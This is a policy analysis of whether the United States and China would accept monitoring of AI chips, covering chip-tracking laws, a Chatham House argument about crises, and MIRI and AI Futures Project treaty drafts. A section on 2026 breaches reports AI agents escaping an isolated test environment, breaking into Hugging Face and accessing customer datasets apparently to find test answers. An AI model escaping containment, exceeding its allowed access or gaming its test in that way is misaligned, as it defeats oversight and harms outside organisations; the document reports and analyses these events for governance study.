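In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that Chinese regulators were considering limiting imports to companies that also bought Chinese chips. That condition would have made little sense if hidden tracking had been the decisive problem, since buying Huawei chips does not make an Nvidia chip any safer. In May 2026 Chinese customs reportedly banned an Nvidia gaming graphics card that AI developers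 had also been using, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*.

The American terms gave Beijing another reason for suspicion, because each H200 had to pass through the United States for testing before it went to China. By November about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

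Chinese buyers were less wary than the regulator. A Reuters review found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects tied to restricted Nvidia chips, including some backed by local governments, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026). China is therefore divided between central officials who want independence from American technology and organisations that want the best chips available. An agreement on monitoring would need the central officials' consent.

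The US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional press release that describes location checks as a requirement. However, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) shows from the bill's text that it was looser, letting the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department could also waive some of the rules, and the bill did not require remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) ("Chip Security Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee").

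Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act and two other bills on China and chips into the annual defence bill. One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips a generation ahead of the H200. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

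Chip tracking may begin before the law requires it. In the same week, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for American government audits. Nvidia's trade association had earlier called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Foster said that Nvidia had told him privately it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Chinese regulator was right that American lawmakers wanted tracked chips, though nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contained a tracker.

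### Imposed tracking and reciprocal monitoring

The Chip Security Act is meant to show whether chips sold abroad have ended up in places such as China. China would learn nothing about America's own chips in return, and one sign of the system's success would be that China obtained fewer chips. Under a reciprocal agreement, both governments would report their chips under the same rules, and each could keep what it declared. China could object strongly to the Act and still see some advantage in a reciprocal agreement.

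China gave up relatively little by refusing the H20, a second-rate chip with a Chinese alternative, so the refusal does not show that it finds tracking intolerable in itself. If it refused a reciprocal agreement, it would give up limits on American AI. The Soviet Union also rejected inspectors on its military sites for decades before it accepted them under a treaty that opened American sites too.

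The refusal could still be a warning. The regulator complained about what the chips might be able to do, and location reporting and remote shutdown can still do harm when a treaty provides for them. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and four include kill switches. An agreement would also cover computing far more sensitive than the H20 was likely to do. Chinese officials have also told the public that tracked chips are dangerous, and they would have to explain why the chips under an agreement were not.

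On balance, the episode is weak evidence of whether China would accept reciprocal monitoring, because China would probably have protested either way. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that China is willing to accept it, and that a willing China would have protested about the H20 with 80% probability and an unwilling one with 95%. The protest should then lower the estimate only from 20% to about 17%.

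The episode is much stronger evidence against the path that Petrie and colleagues sketched. If American export policy introduces the hardware first, Beijing will probably associate it with that policy when someone later proposes it for a treaty. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns of a related risk, that a badly designed Chip Security Act could erode trust in American chips generally. A better test would be to offer China a jointly designed device that both countries had to install, but there is no public record of such an offer.

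### Chinese chips and American ones

China's move to its own chips changes who has to trust whom. When Chinese data centres ran on Nvidia hardware, an American company could in principle build in the monitoring feature, and China had to worry about what else the feature did. If they run on Huawei chips, a Chinese company would have to build it in, which American export law could not compel. The US government would then have to worry about hidden flaws.

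Beijing might find this arrangement easier to accept because it would know the design and could gradually leave the agreement. Aarne and Petrie note that a state with its own chip industry can do this by making chips without the device. For the same reasons, the agreement would reassure the United States less. Aarne and Petrie expect a first census of chips to draw on manufacturers' records, but they warn that governments may be able to make companies falsify them. The redundant design, with a processor from each side, would suit this situation best, though it would also require American observers in Chinese chip factories.

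There is very little evidence on whether the United States would accept such features in its own chips. The Chip Security Act applies only to chips sent abroad, and Nvidia's new software requirement applies only to customers outside the country. That does not amount to a refusal, since a law against smuggling does not need to cover chips used inside the country. Petrie and colleagues suggest that Washington could require tamper protection and verification features in the chips it buys for high-security work. American developers also have their own reasons to want protection against theft, but in both cases the devices would be American and under American control.

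Under the redundant design, every monitored American chip would work only if a processor made in China authorized it. Washington may well object, given how it has treated Chinese equipment in less sensitive places. A 2020 law set up a fund to help small American telephone companies remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their networks because of fears about spying and sabotage. The Chinese regulator later raised similar fears about the H20.

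## Chatham House's argument that only a crisis would bring agreement

Some analysts expect that only a crisis would overcome objections like these and lead either country to accept monitoring. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed version of this view in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March by Chatham House, a British research institute on international affairs. They judge that binding international rules on the most advanced AI are close to impossible for now, and that rapid progress may have to wait for a disaster. They discuss enforceable agreements in general rather than compute monitoring in particular, but verification is their main reason for pessimism about China.

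### The premises about Washington and Beijing

Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI companies by treaty, because it hosts many of the largest ones and can regulate them at home if it wants to. China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that anyone would need to copy it. In its view, an enforceable agreement is therefore politically untenable for both countries at present. A crisis could change this by making it worse to do nothing than to cooperate. It would also force leaders to decide quickly and weaken the people who would normally block a deal.

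Wilkinson and colleagues have some evidence for their premise about the United States. They cite the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and a December 2025 executive order aimed at state AI laws, both of which show a government shielding its industry. But the ability to regulate at home is a poor reason to refuse a treaty, because a treaty could limit Chinese training runs, which American law cannot do. The premise holds only if the United States expects to stay ahead or does not much fear Chinese AI.

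Treasury Secretary Bessent's remarks in November suggest that Washington fears Chinese AI but would still rather stay ahead than accept limits. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as calling Chinese models dangerous and blaming them for AI-based attacks. Bessent concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If the government reasons this way, growing alarm about AI may not make it more interested in limits.

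Wilkinson and colleagues give no source for the premise about China, and none of their paper's 88 footnotes supports it. They interviewed experts in 2025, but describe them as experts on crises. The premise may still be right, since few governments would let a rival copy their most valuable software. In that case it should also apply to the United States, whose developers have at least as much to lose. It also fits some Chinese developers badly. DeepSeek, for example, has published the weights of leading models, so it mainly has its training methods left to protect.

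Even if the claim is right, it does not rule out compute monitoring. A government can declare its chips, let them report their location or admit inspectors to count them without revealing a model's weights. Power meters are harder to reconcile with the claim, because a running record of a data centre's activity might show when a large training run began and roughly how big it was, and Beijing could regard that as part of the training process. The neutral data centre that engineers proposed in 2025 would handle the weights themselves, although its computers would release only test results.

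Wilkinson and colleagues mention two kinds of monitoring that don't require access to model weights, but don't connect them to what they say about China. They recommend investing in chips with a "call-home" function, which would track where and how people use them. They also suggest that outsiders could watch AI systems through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch a market before they inspect a firm's books. They see this as a stopgap while comprehensive monitoring remains politically infeasible, and think a crisis might later make stricter requirements acceptable.

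So the premise about China does not lead to the conclusion for a cap on the number of chips. Another premise might, since China's internet regulator has already objected to chips that report their location, though nobody had offered China reciprocal terms. The American premise is unaffected, because a government that does not want limits has no use for any method of checking them.

### What five earlier crises changed

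Wilkinson and colleagues look to history for evidence that a crisis could end the deadlock. They discuss the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic at some length, and briefly mention the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The table combines their account with dates and details from other sources.

| Crisis | Main international change | Time taken | What great powers opened to outsiders |
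|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and on emergency help | 5 months to adopt | Nothing compulsory beyond reports of their own accidents |
| Attacks of September 2001 | UN Security Council order to cut off terrorist funding | 17 days | Nothing new under the order, which states enforced through their own laws |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks | Board in 2009, first Basel III rules in 2010 | Compulsory assessments by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from 2010 |
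| WannaCry, May 2017 | Clearer norms against attacks on services such as hospitals | No new treaty | Nothing |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | More than 5 years | A World Health Organization (WHO) team visited Wuhan in 2021, and China refused the proposed follow-up |

After Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed on treaties that Wilkinson and colleagues say Cold War tensions had previously blocked. They already had a place to negotiate, the IAEA. But the treaties mainly required a state to report accidents that might affect its neighbours. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remained voluntary, and foreign inspectors gained no right to enter Soviet reactors.

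The accident may also have helped indirectly, as one of several pressures that led Gorbachev to let inspectors into military sites. That would be a closer precedent for compute monitoring than the accident treaties, but Wilkinson and colleagues do not make this argument.

The financial crisis did more than the other four crises to open great powers to outside scrutiny. In 2010 the IMF made regular assessments of financial stability compulsory for 25 economies, including the United States, China and Russia. Visiting assessors question regulators and estimate how banks would cope with a shock. These assessments are probably the best support for the argument in any of its precedents, but Wilkinson and colleagues do not mention them. They are still far less intrusive than an arms inspection, because the assessors do not work for a rival's intelligence service and a government can withhold confidential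 data about individual banks.

Wilkinson and colleagues also point out that poorer countries had little say in the new financial rules, which richer countries then imposed on them. The IAEA's reforms after the Gulf War were similarly lopsided. After an AI crisis, the United States and China might likewise agree to monitor everybody else's chips.

WannaCry is the closest precedent to AI and probably the weakest. The malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost about $8 billion worldwide, including £92 million for Britain's National Health Service. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with clarifying internationally which targets states should leave alone, but their footnote dates the relevant UN norms to 2015, two years before the attack. They concede that it produced very little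 international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready.

The Chatham House paper treats Covid-19 as a warning that even a huge crisis can fail to bring effective agreement. Estimates of excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million, yet governments blamed each other and hoarded vaccines, and the agreement that eventually followed left important commitments non-binding. The dispute over the origin of the virus bears more directly on inspection than anything in the paper. International experts spent four weeks in China in early 2021, but that July the Chinese government rejected a WHO plan for further work that included laboratory audits. China had strong reasons to fear blame, and would have similar reasons after an AI accident in a Chinese laboratory.

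Including Covid-19 makes this sample of five crises fairer than one made up only of successes. But because every case is a crisis, the sample cannot show that agreement requires one. Wilkinson and colleagues also give a counterexample, the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which governments agreed to phase down a group of refrigerant gases without a sudden disaster forcing them to. They used an American-led draft that had existed for years. None of the five crises led rivals to limit a technology that each hoped would give it a military advantage.

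### The conditions for a useful crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it is hard to deny, hurts all the major powers about equally, and occurs in a field where technical experts already have authority and institutions for coordination already exist. The financial crisis met these conditions, but Covid-19 did not, because its origin was disputed, politicians attacked the experts, and the WHO had no power to enforce anything.

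Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises speed up mechanisms that governments already have and rarely create new ones. No international body counts AI chips today, and in a crisis governments would probably turn to institutions they already have, such as national regulators, cyber response teams and the government institutes that test AI models, rather than create one.

For this reason Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties now, in separate parts that they could combine to suit the emergency. They would also give the AI testing institutes formal duties in a crisis and organise exercises in which officials practise their response. These proposals are sensible, and Baker's nuclear study reached a similar conclusion. But the need for such preparation weakens the claim that a crisis matters most. Attention fades after a disaster, probably sooner than engineers could set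 up full verification, so a crisis might lead to monitoring only if governments had already done much of the work without one.

Some of the lessons are hard to reconcile. From the financial crisis, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the best prospects for agreement come from economic and infrastructure failures that hit every major power. From WannaCry, they conclude that narrow technical crises may be easier to coordinate on than broad disruption. Together, these lessons cover a great many possible events. Wilkinson and colleagues do not say how large a crisis would have to be, how likely one is, or how soon agreement should follow, so a defender of the argument could always say that a crisis that produced no agreement was the wrong size.

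### The breaches of 2026

Wilkinson and colleagues' list of possible crises included model failures that show people have less control than they assumed. One occurred four months later, when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a supposedly isolated environment where OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

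About 700 agents took part in the breach over roughly two and a half days, according to a later lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and believed they were looking for the answers to their test. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that some observers called the breach a "warning shot" when OpenAI disclosed it.

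Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists other incidents: Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations between April and July, and a Google Gemini model entered those of three companies in May. In June, the agents entered an Australian health statistics service. In September, OpenAI disclosed unexpected activity by its agents on several American government websites.

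According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the figure counts losses of control the company reported, not confirmed attacks on outsiders.

California's attorney general filed the suit on 16 November, seeking court orders and penalties under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit fits the Chatham House argument well because the state relied on laws it already had. But the case concerns one company's conduct within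 the United States, and a win for California would not give China access to American data centres.

The main result between governments was the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced on 25 September, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The breaches plausibly encouraged it, though the summit might have produced something similar anyway. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, names unauthorised access by an AI agent as a likely trigger for an alert. He notes that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Even a notification system would therefore require new domestic rules, though not foreign inspectors.

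Competition otherwise continued much as before. Just before the September summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. The US government tightened its chip controls again in November.

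Trump softened his language a little after the Shenzhen summit. Frudd reports that Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and neither Trump's remark nor the Chinese promise mentioned inspection.

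### A crisis that was too small, or a remedy that is too easy

Defenders of the Chatham House argument can reasonably reply that the events of July were not the kind of crisis it requires. Nobody reported any deaths, and the damage was tiny compared with WannaCry's. The known victims were mostly American companies, along with an Australian government service, so the harm did not fall equally on the major powers. China could regard the events as an American company's mistake. Some specialists did not count them as a crisis. In late September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) were still writing in *Before the first AI crisis* as if the first one lay ahead.

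Under the argument's conditions, the July breach should not have produced an enforceable agreement, so the lack of one does not refute the argument. It also offers little support, since someone who thought that crises never lead to inspections would have predicted the same outcome. One of the paper's smaller predictions looks accurate. Wilkinson and colleagues called AI a peripheral concern for decision-makers and expected this to change within 24 months. Six months later the American and Chinese presidents were discussing it at a summit, though they have so far shown little willingness to accept limits.

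A less encouraging reading is that crises tend to produce hotlines rather than inspections, because a hotline lets leaders respond to public alarm while exposing almost nothing. Chernobyl led to a duty to notify, and the Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline and a test ban that needed no inspectors. An incident channel followed shortly after the breaches of 2026, though they may not have caused it.

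A simple calculation shows how both readings could be right about different crises. Let D be the harm that a government expects without any agreement, r the share of it that a measure would prevent, and C what the measure costs in lost advantage and exposed secrets. The measure is worth having if

rD > C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a channel would prevent 10% of the harm and have drawbacks scored at 1 point, while compute monitoring, which here includes a channel, would prevent 50% and have drawbacks scored at 35 points.

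| Situation | Expected harm | Net value of a channel | Net value of monitoring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a crisis | 20 | +1 | −25 | Channel |
| After a moderate crisis | 80 | +7 | +5 | Channel |
| After a severe crisis | 200 | +19 | +65 | Monitoring |
| After a severe crisis that raises the cost of monitoring to 100 | 200 | +19 | 0 | Channel |

After the moderate crisis, the government finds monitoring worth having but still prefers the channel. After a severe crisis it prefers monitoring, as Wilkinson and colleagues would expect. In the last row, the severe crisis also convinces the government that AI is a decisive weapon. Falling behind or exposing its data centres then looks far more dangerous, so it again prefers the channel. Bessent's view that American laboratories must stay ahead because Chinese models are dangerous is an example of this effect. Wilkinson and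 colleagues allow for a crisis that makes doing nothing look worse, but pay much less attention to one that makes cooperating look worse.

Whether a crisis leads to agreement therefore depends largely on whom the two governments blame. If an AI system shut down banks in both countries and neither government suspected the other, D would rise for both and C might not change. If Washington traced the attack to a Chinese model, it would be more likely to respond with sanctions and a bigger AI programme. AI incidents may be especially likely to lead to the second outcome, because an attacker could claim to have lost control of a system it had used deliberately.

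Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the United States and China can manage, according to VOA. He thinks cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. His view counts against the expectation that near-parity will bring agreement, since rivals that are nearly level may each still hope to win.

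Wilkinson and colleagues view hotlines more favourably, as a possible foundation for better monitoring later. The incident channel could become one if officials on both sides got used to exchanging technical facts and came to want ways of checking them. If the Cold War is a guide, this could take a long time. Moscow and Washington agreed on their hotline in June 1963, but American inspectors did not make their first treaty visits to Soviet missile sites until 1988.

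## Two detailed proposals that assume consent

Chatham House wanted governments to draft treaties before a crisis, so they would have something to sign when one came. Two American groups have already done much of that work. Researchers at MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025, and in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Both groups assume that governments have decided to cooperate, and work out what those governments should do next.

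The proposals also give reasons to think the governments might agree, but these reasons support three claims that are easy to confuse, namely that consent is rational, that it is possible, and that it is likely. Consent is rational if a government, given what it wants and believes, would be better off with monitoring than refusing it. Consent is possible if some realistic course of events would lead to it, and likely if it is more probable than not. Rational consent can still be unlikely. In 1963 Washington and Moscow both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

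### MIRI's thresholds and inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher also co-wrote MIRI's earlier report on verification mechanisms. The agreement's main limits are on the number of operations in a training run. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each H100.

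| Limit | Operations | Rule | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | Larger runs need approval and monitoring | 18 days |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 | No larger runs to train existing models further | 6 months |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 | No larger runs at all | 5 years |

Under the agreement, no one could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if kept in the same building, so the agreement could apply to university departments as well as giant data centres.

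The Strict Threshold is also lower than the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using these models but not train new ones on that scale.

Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because Scher and colleagues doubt that anything less would reliably show what the chips were doing. Tamper-resistant features in the chips might later reduce the number of inspections. Owners would declare their chips, but police and intelligence agencies would also search for undeclared ones, since each power would assume that the other was hiding some. Inspectors would not have to judge the purpose of a training run, because any unauthorised run that breaks the limits would count under the draft as an attempt to build superintelligence.

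The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below even the Monitored Threshold. They would therefore ban research that advances general AI, and check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. Larger permitted training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. A government that signed would have to accept monitoring of its scientists' work as well as its chips.

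The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. Each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the monitoring. The council would approve challenge inspections, and its "proactive" decisions would need consensus. If the consensus rule covers challenge inspections, as the wording of Article III suggests, either power could block an inspection on its own territory. That would make the agreement easier to sign but less useful for monitoring the two states that matter most.

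The draft's definition of national technical means might be harder to accept, because it includes "cyber" and "signals" capabilities, which go well beyond the satellites that SALT I protected. China or the United States might hesitate to recognise a rival's hacking as a legitimate way to check compliance.

### Why MIRI thinks both powers would sign

Scher and colleagues give fear as the main reason governments would consent. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should make governments act. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025, but believe that political will would follow if leaders understood the danger.

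They also make a strategic argument, which may persuade officials who doubt the extinction risk. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it would probably take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. Anyone who wants to slow down therefore has a reason to bind the other power and then everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to follow the two leaders, encouraged by access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, pressed by sanctions.

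This does not explain why a government would want to slow down. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the drawbacks include the loss of the American lead in AI and of some of the technology's benefits, costs to industry, and the risk that inspectors will learn sensitive information. They would accept these drawbacks because they consider racing far more dangerous. It would be rational for a government that shared this view to consent, but that does not make it likely that governments will come to share it.

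In the notes to the articles, Scher and colleagues cite earlier treaties. They say these show that similar mechanisms are politically feasible, but not that they would work for AI. The preamble follows that of the NPT, which now has 191 parties. The note to Article I, the basic promise not to build superintelligence, compares it with the corresponding promise in the NPT and with a protocol that bans blinding laser weapons. The notes on the governing bodies in Article III cite the INF Treaty and the START agreements.

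These precedents differ greatly as evidence that states would consent. The laser protocol shows that states can ban a weapon before it is in wide use, but it has no inspection system. The NPT does not oblige the nuclear powers to accept inspection, whereas the draft would place the two leading AI powers under close monitoring. The INF and START treaties are better evidence because Washington and Moscow admitted each other's inspectors, but those inspectors mostly counted weapons at declared military sites. None of the agreements put much of a leading civilian industry and its research under a rival's supervision.

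The draft would also require its members to achieve more than the NPT has. Scher and colleagues point out that India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and acquired nuclear weapons, and that North Korea, a former member, acquired them too. They say even one such failure would be unacceptable with superintelligence.

### Plan A's sequence

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it treats the plan as plausible enough to aim for. It appeared on 9 July 2026 and was still being corrected on 23 September, according to the Japanese site Timewell. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project and once worked on governance at OpenAI, supplied many of the main ideas. His team's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ended badly.

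Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the order of events. It is a sympathetic account by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text. In the late 2020s, several alarming advances, which Alexander calls "Mythos moments" after an Anthropic model, convince the American government that it cannot control the situation while the race continues. Analysts warn that China will gain a dangerous advantage if America slows down alone, so the president proposes joint regulation and China agrees. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

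The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. The few companies that design and make them may sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send auditors to check. The governments then search for existing chips by checking customer records and looking for large data centres, which are easy to spot, and they expect to find 98.5% of the chips. These chips go to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each side's auditors can visit the whitesites, and monitoring equipment there shows both sides what the chips are doing.

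Both countries continue to develop AI under a limit on capability, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when their systems are about as capable as the most gifted people. They use these systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and build it in 2040.

Two further measures would take the deal well beyond monitoring. Companies would have to publish how they train their models. Each country would also be able to destroy the other's newest computing capacity if the deal broke down, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo. Each might hold switches that could disable the other's chips, or the United States might build data centres in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

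| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on development | A fixed ceiling on training, which the parties can change | A capability ceiling that both powers raise together |
| Duration | Possibly decades | Until about 2040, or longer if safety research fails |
| AI research | Restricted | Mostly published |
| Disputes between the two powers | Consensus and vetoes in a council | Direct bargaining between governments |
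| Last resort | Sanctions, then action to disrupt a forbidden project | Destruction of each other's newest compute |

The proposals also differ in how many hidden chips they can tolerate. Koopmanschap and Barten counted 20.2 million chips. If 1.5% of them stayed hidden, those chips, about 300,000 in all, could together reach MIRI's Strict Threshold in a little over two hours, and a tenth of them could reach it in a day. Plan A can tolerate this many hidden chips because it estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues say the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share of the total, so they would probably demand a much more thorough search.

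Even a successful search would not help if the compute needed became small enough. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter asked what would keep both governments in a deal once they knew of an algorithm so efficient that each could secretly run superintelligence. Another replied that he would expect disaster in that case anyway, and wanted research restrictions mainly to delay it.

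### Why Plan A's authors think both powers might agree

Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours three reasons for Washington to accept a deal. AI systems might escape human control. A few company bosses, or one president, might use them to take over the country. Other countries might start a war because they feared what America was about to do. He thinks any one of these should be enough, and that even an official who cares only about beating China should worry about whether the United States will remain a democracy.

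He was less confident about Beijing. He thinks Chinese leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side, and that they will probably not want a deal while they hold both beliefs. Incidents such as the Hugging Face breach might change the first belief. The second might change if they concluded that America's compute advantage would keep it ahead until superintelligence arrived. Alexander describes the deal as an enforced tie, which appeals to the losing side.

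The two sides' incentives therefore pull in opposite directions. Aarne and Petrie's rule for chip-based agreements shows when both could want to sign. A government prefers an agreement, which is worth 1, to a race if

W(1 − d)p < 1,

where W is the value of winning, d the chance of catastrophe and p the government's own estimate of its chance of winning otherwise. The table again takes W as 1.5, with illustrative beliefs.

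| Chance of catastrophe | Washington's estimate of winning | Beijing's estimate of winning | Value of racing to Washington | Value of racing to Beijing | Who prefers a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 30% | 1.08 | 0.41 | Beijing only |
| 10% | 80% | 75% | 1.08 | 1.01 | Neither |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.68 | Both |
| 20% | 80% | 75% | 0.96 | 0.90 | Both |

In the second and fourth rows, both governments expect to win, so at least one of them is wrong. Chris McGuire describes a rivalry in which America leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which resembles the second row. The fourth row shows that a greater fear of AI can outweigh this optimism. If the only change were that Chinese leaders realised they were losing, the situation would move from the second row to the first, where Washington still refuses.

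In the second row a 10% risk of catastrophe is not enough to make both governments sign, contrary to what Scher and colleagues argue. They could fairly reply that the rule treats extinction as no worse than losing the race. If each government scored extinction at −1 instead of 0, the value of racing in that row would fall to 0.98 and 0.91, and both would sign. Whether consent is rational depends heavily on such judgements, and neither group has much evidence about how leaders in Beijing or Washington make them.

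To show that a deal is possible, Kokotajlo points to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union became allies soon after being, in effect, enemies. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union made the alliance possible almost immediately. The example shows how quickly governments can change course, but it is a poor precedent for monitoring, because the allies coordinated their campaigns and shipped supplies without inspecting each other's secret weapons. As Kokotajlo mentions, the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project at the time.

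### What probability the authors attach to it

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports a range of 3–15% among the individual authors. The figures may come from different versions of the estimate, since Kokotajlo has already changed his view of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Both ranges imply that the authors consider consent possible but unlikely.

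Friedman also reports that the proposal's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Continued compliance, the last stage of acceptance, is therefore about as likely to fail as to hold, even if the two powers pass the earlier stages. If the chance of adoption is 10%, the chance that they adopt the plan and keep it in good order for a decade is about 5%.

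These numbers are a limited guide to whether governments would accept compute monitoring, because Plan A also requires open research, a shared capability ceiling and mutual vulnerability to destruction. Governments could accept monitoring without any of these. The authors should therefore put the chance that the United States and China accept some form of monitoring at least as high as the chance of Plan A, and probably higher. "Something like it" is also too vague for anyone to score the estimates later. The plan prompted a separate poll on its feasibility.

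### Whether China would see a way to hold it back

Friedman argues that Plan A mistakes a shared interest for a bargain that both sides could accept. Both powers may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites linked to the armed forces. Plan A offers China access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Friedman expects Beijing to see it as containment enforced by technology.

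Kokotajlo answers that negotiators can adjust the terms. In the scenario, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but locks in some of its advantage in compute, and he says either side could demand more. Making part of the compute gap permanent might still make Beijing suspicious, because the treaty could look like the American chip controls with Chinese consent.

Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still refuse. They might prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under an arrangement that exposed research, constrained the armed forces and reduced the Communist Party's control. This is a serious objection to both proposals, which rely on leaders changing their minds as they learn more. But Friedman infers these preferences from official policy in general, and cites no Chinese official who has rejected an offer of this kind.

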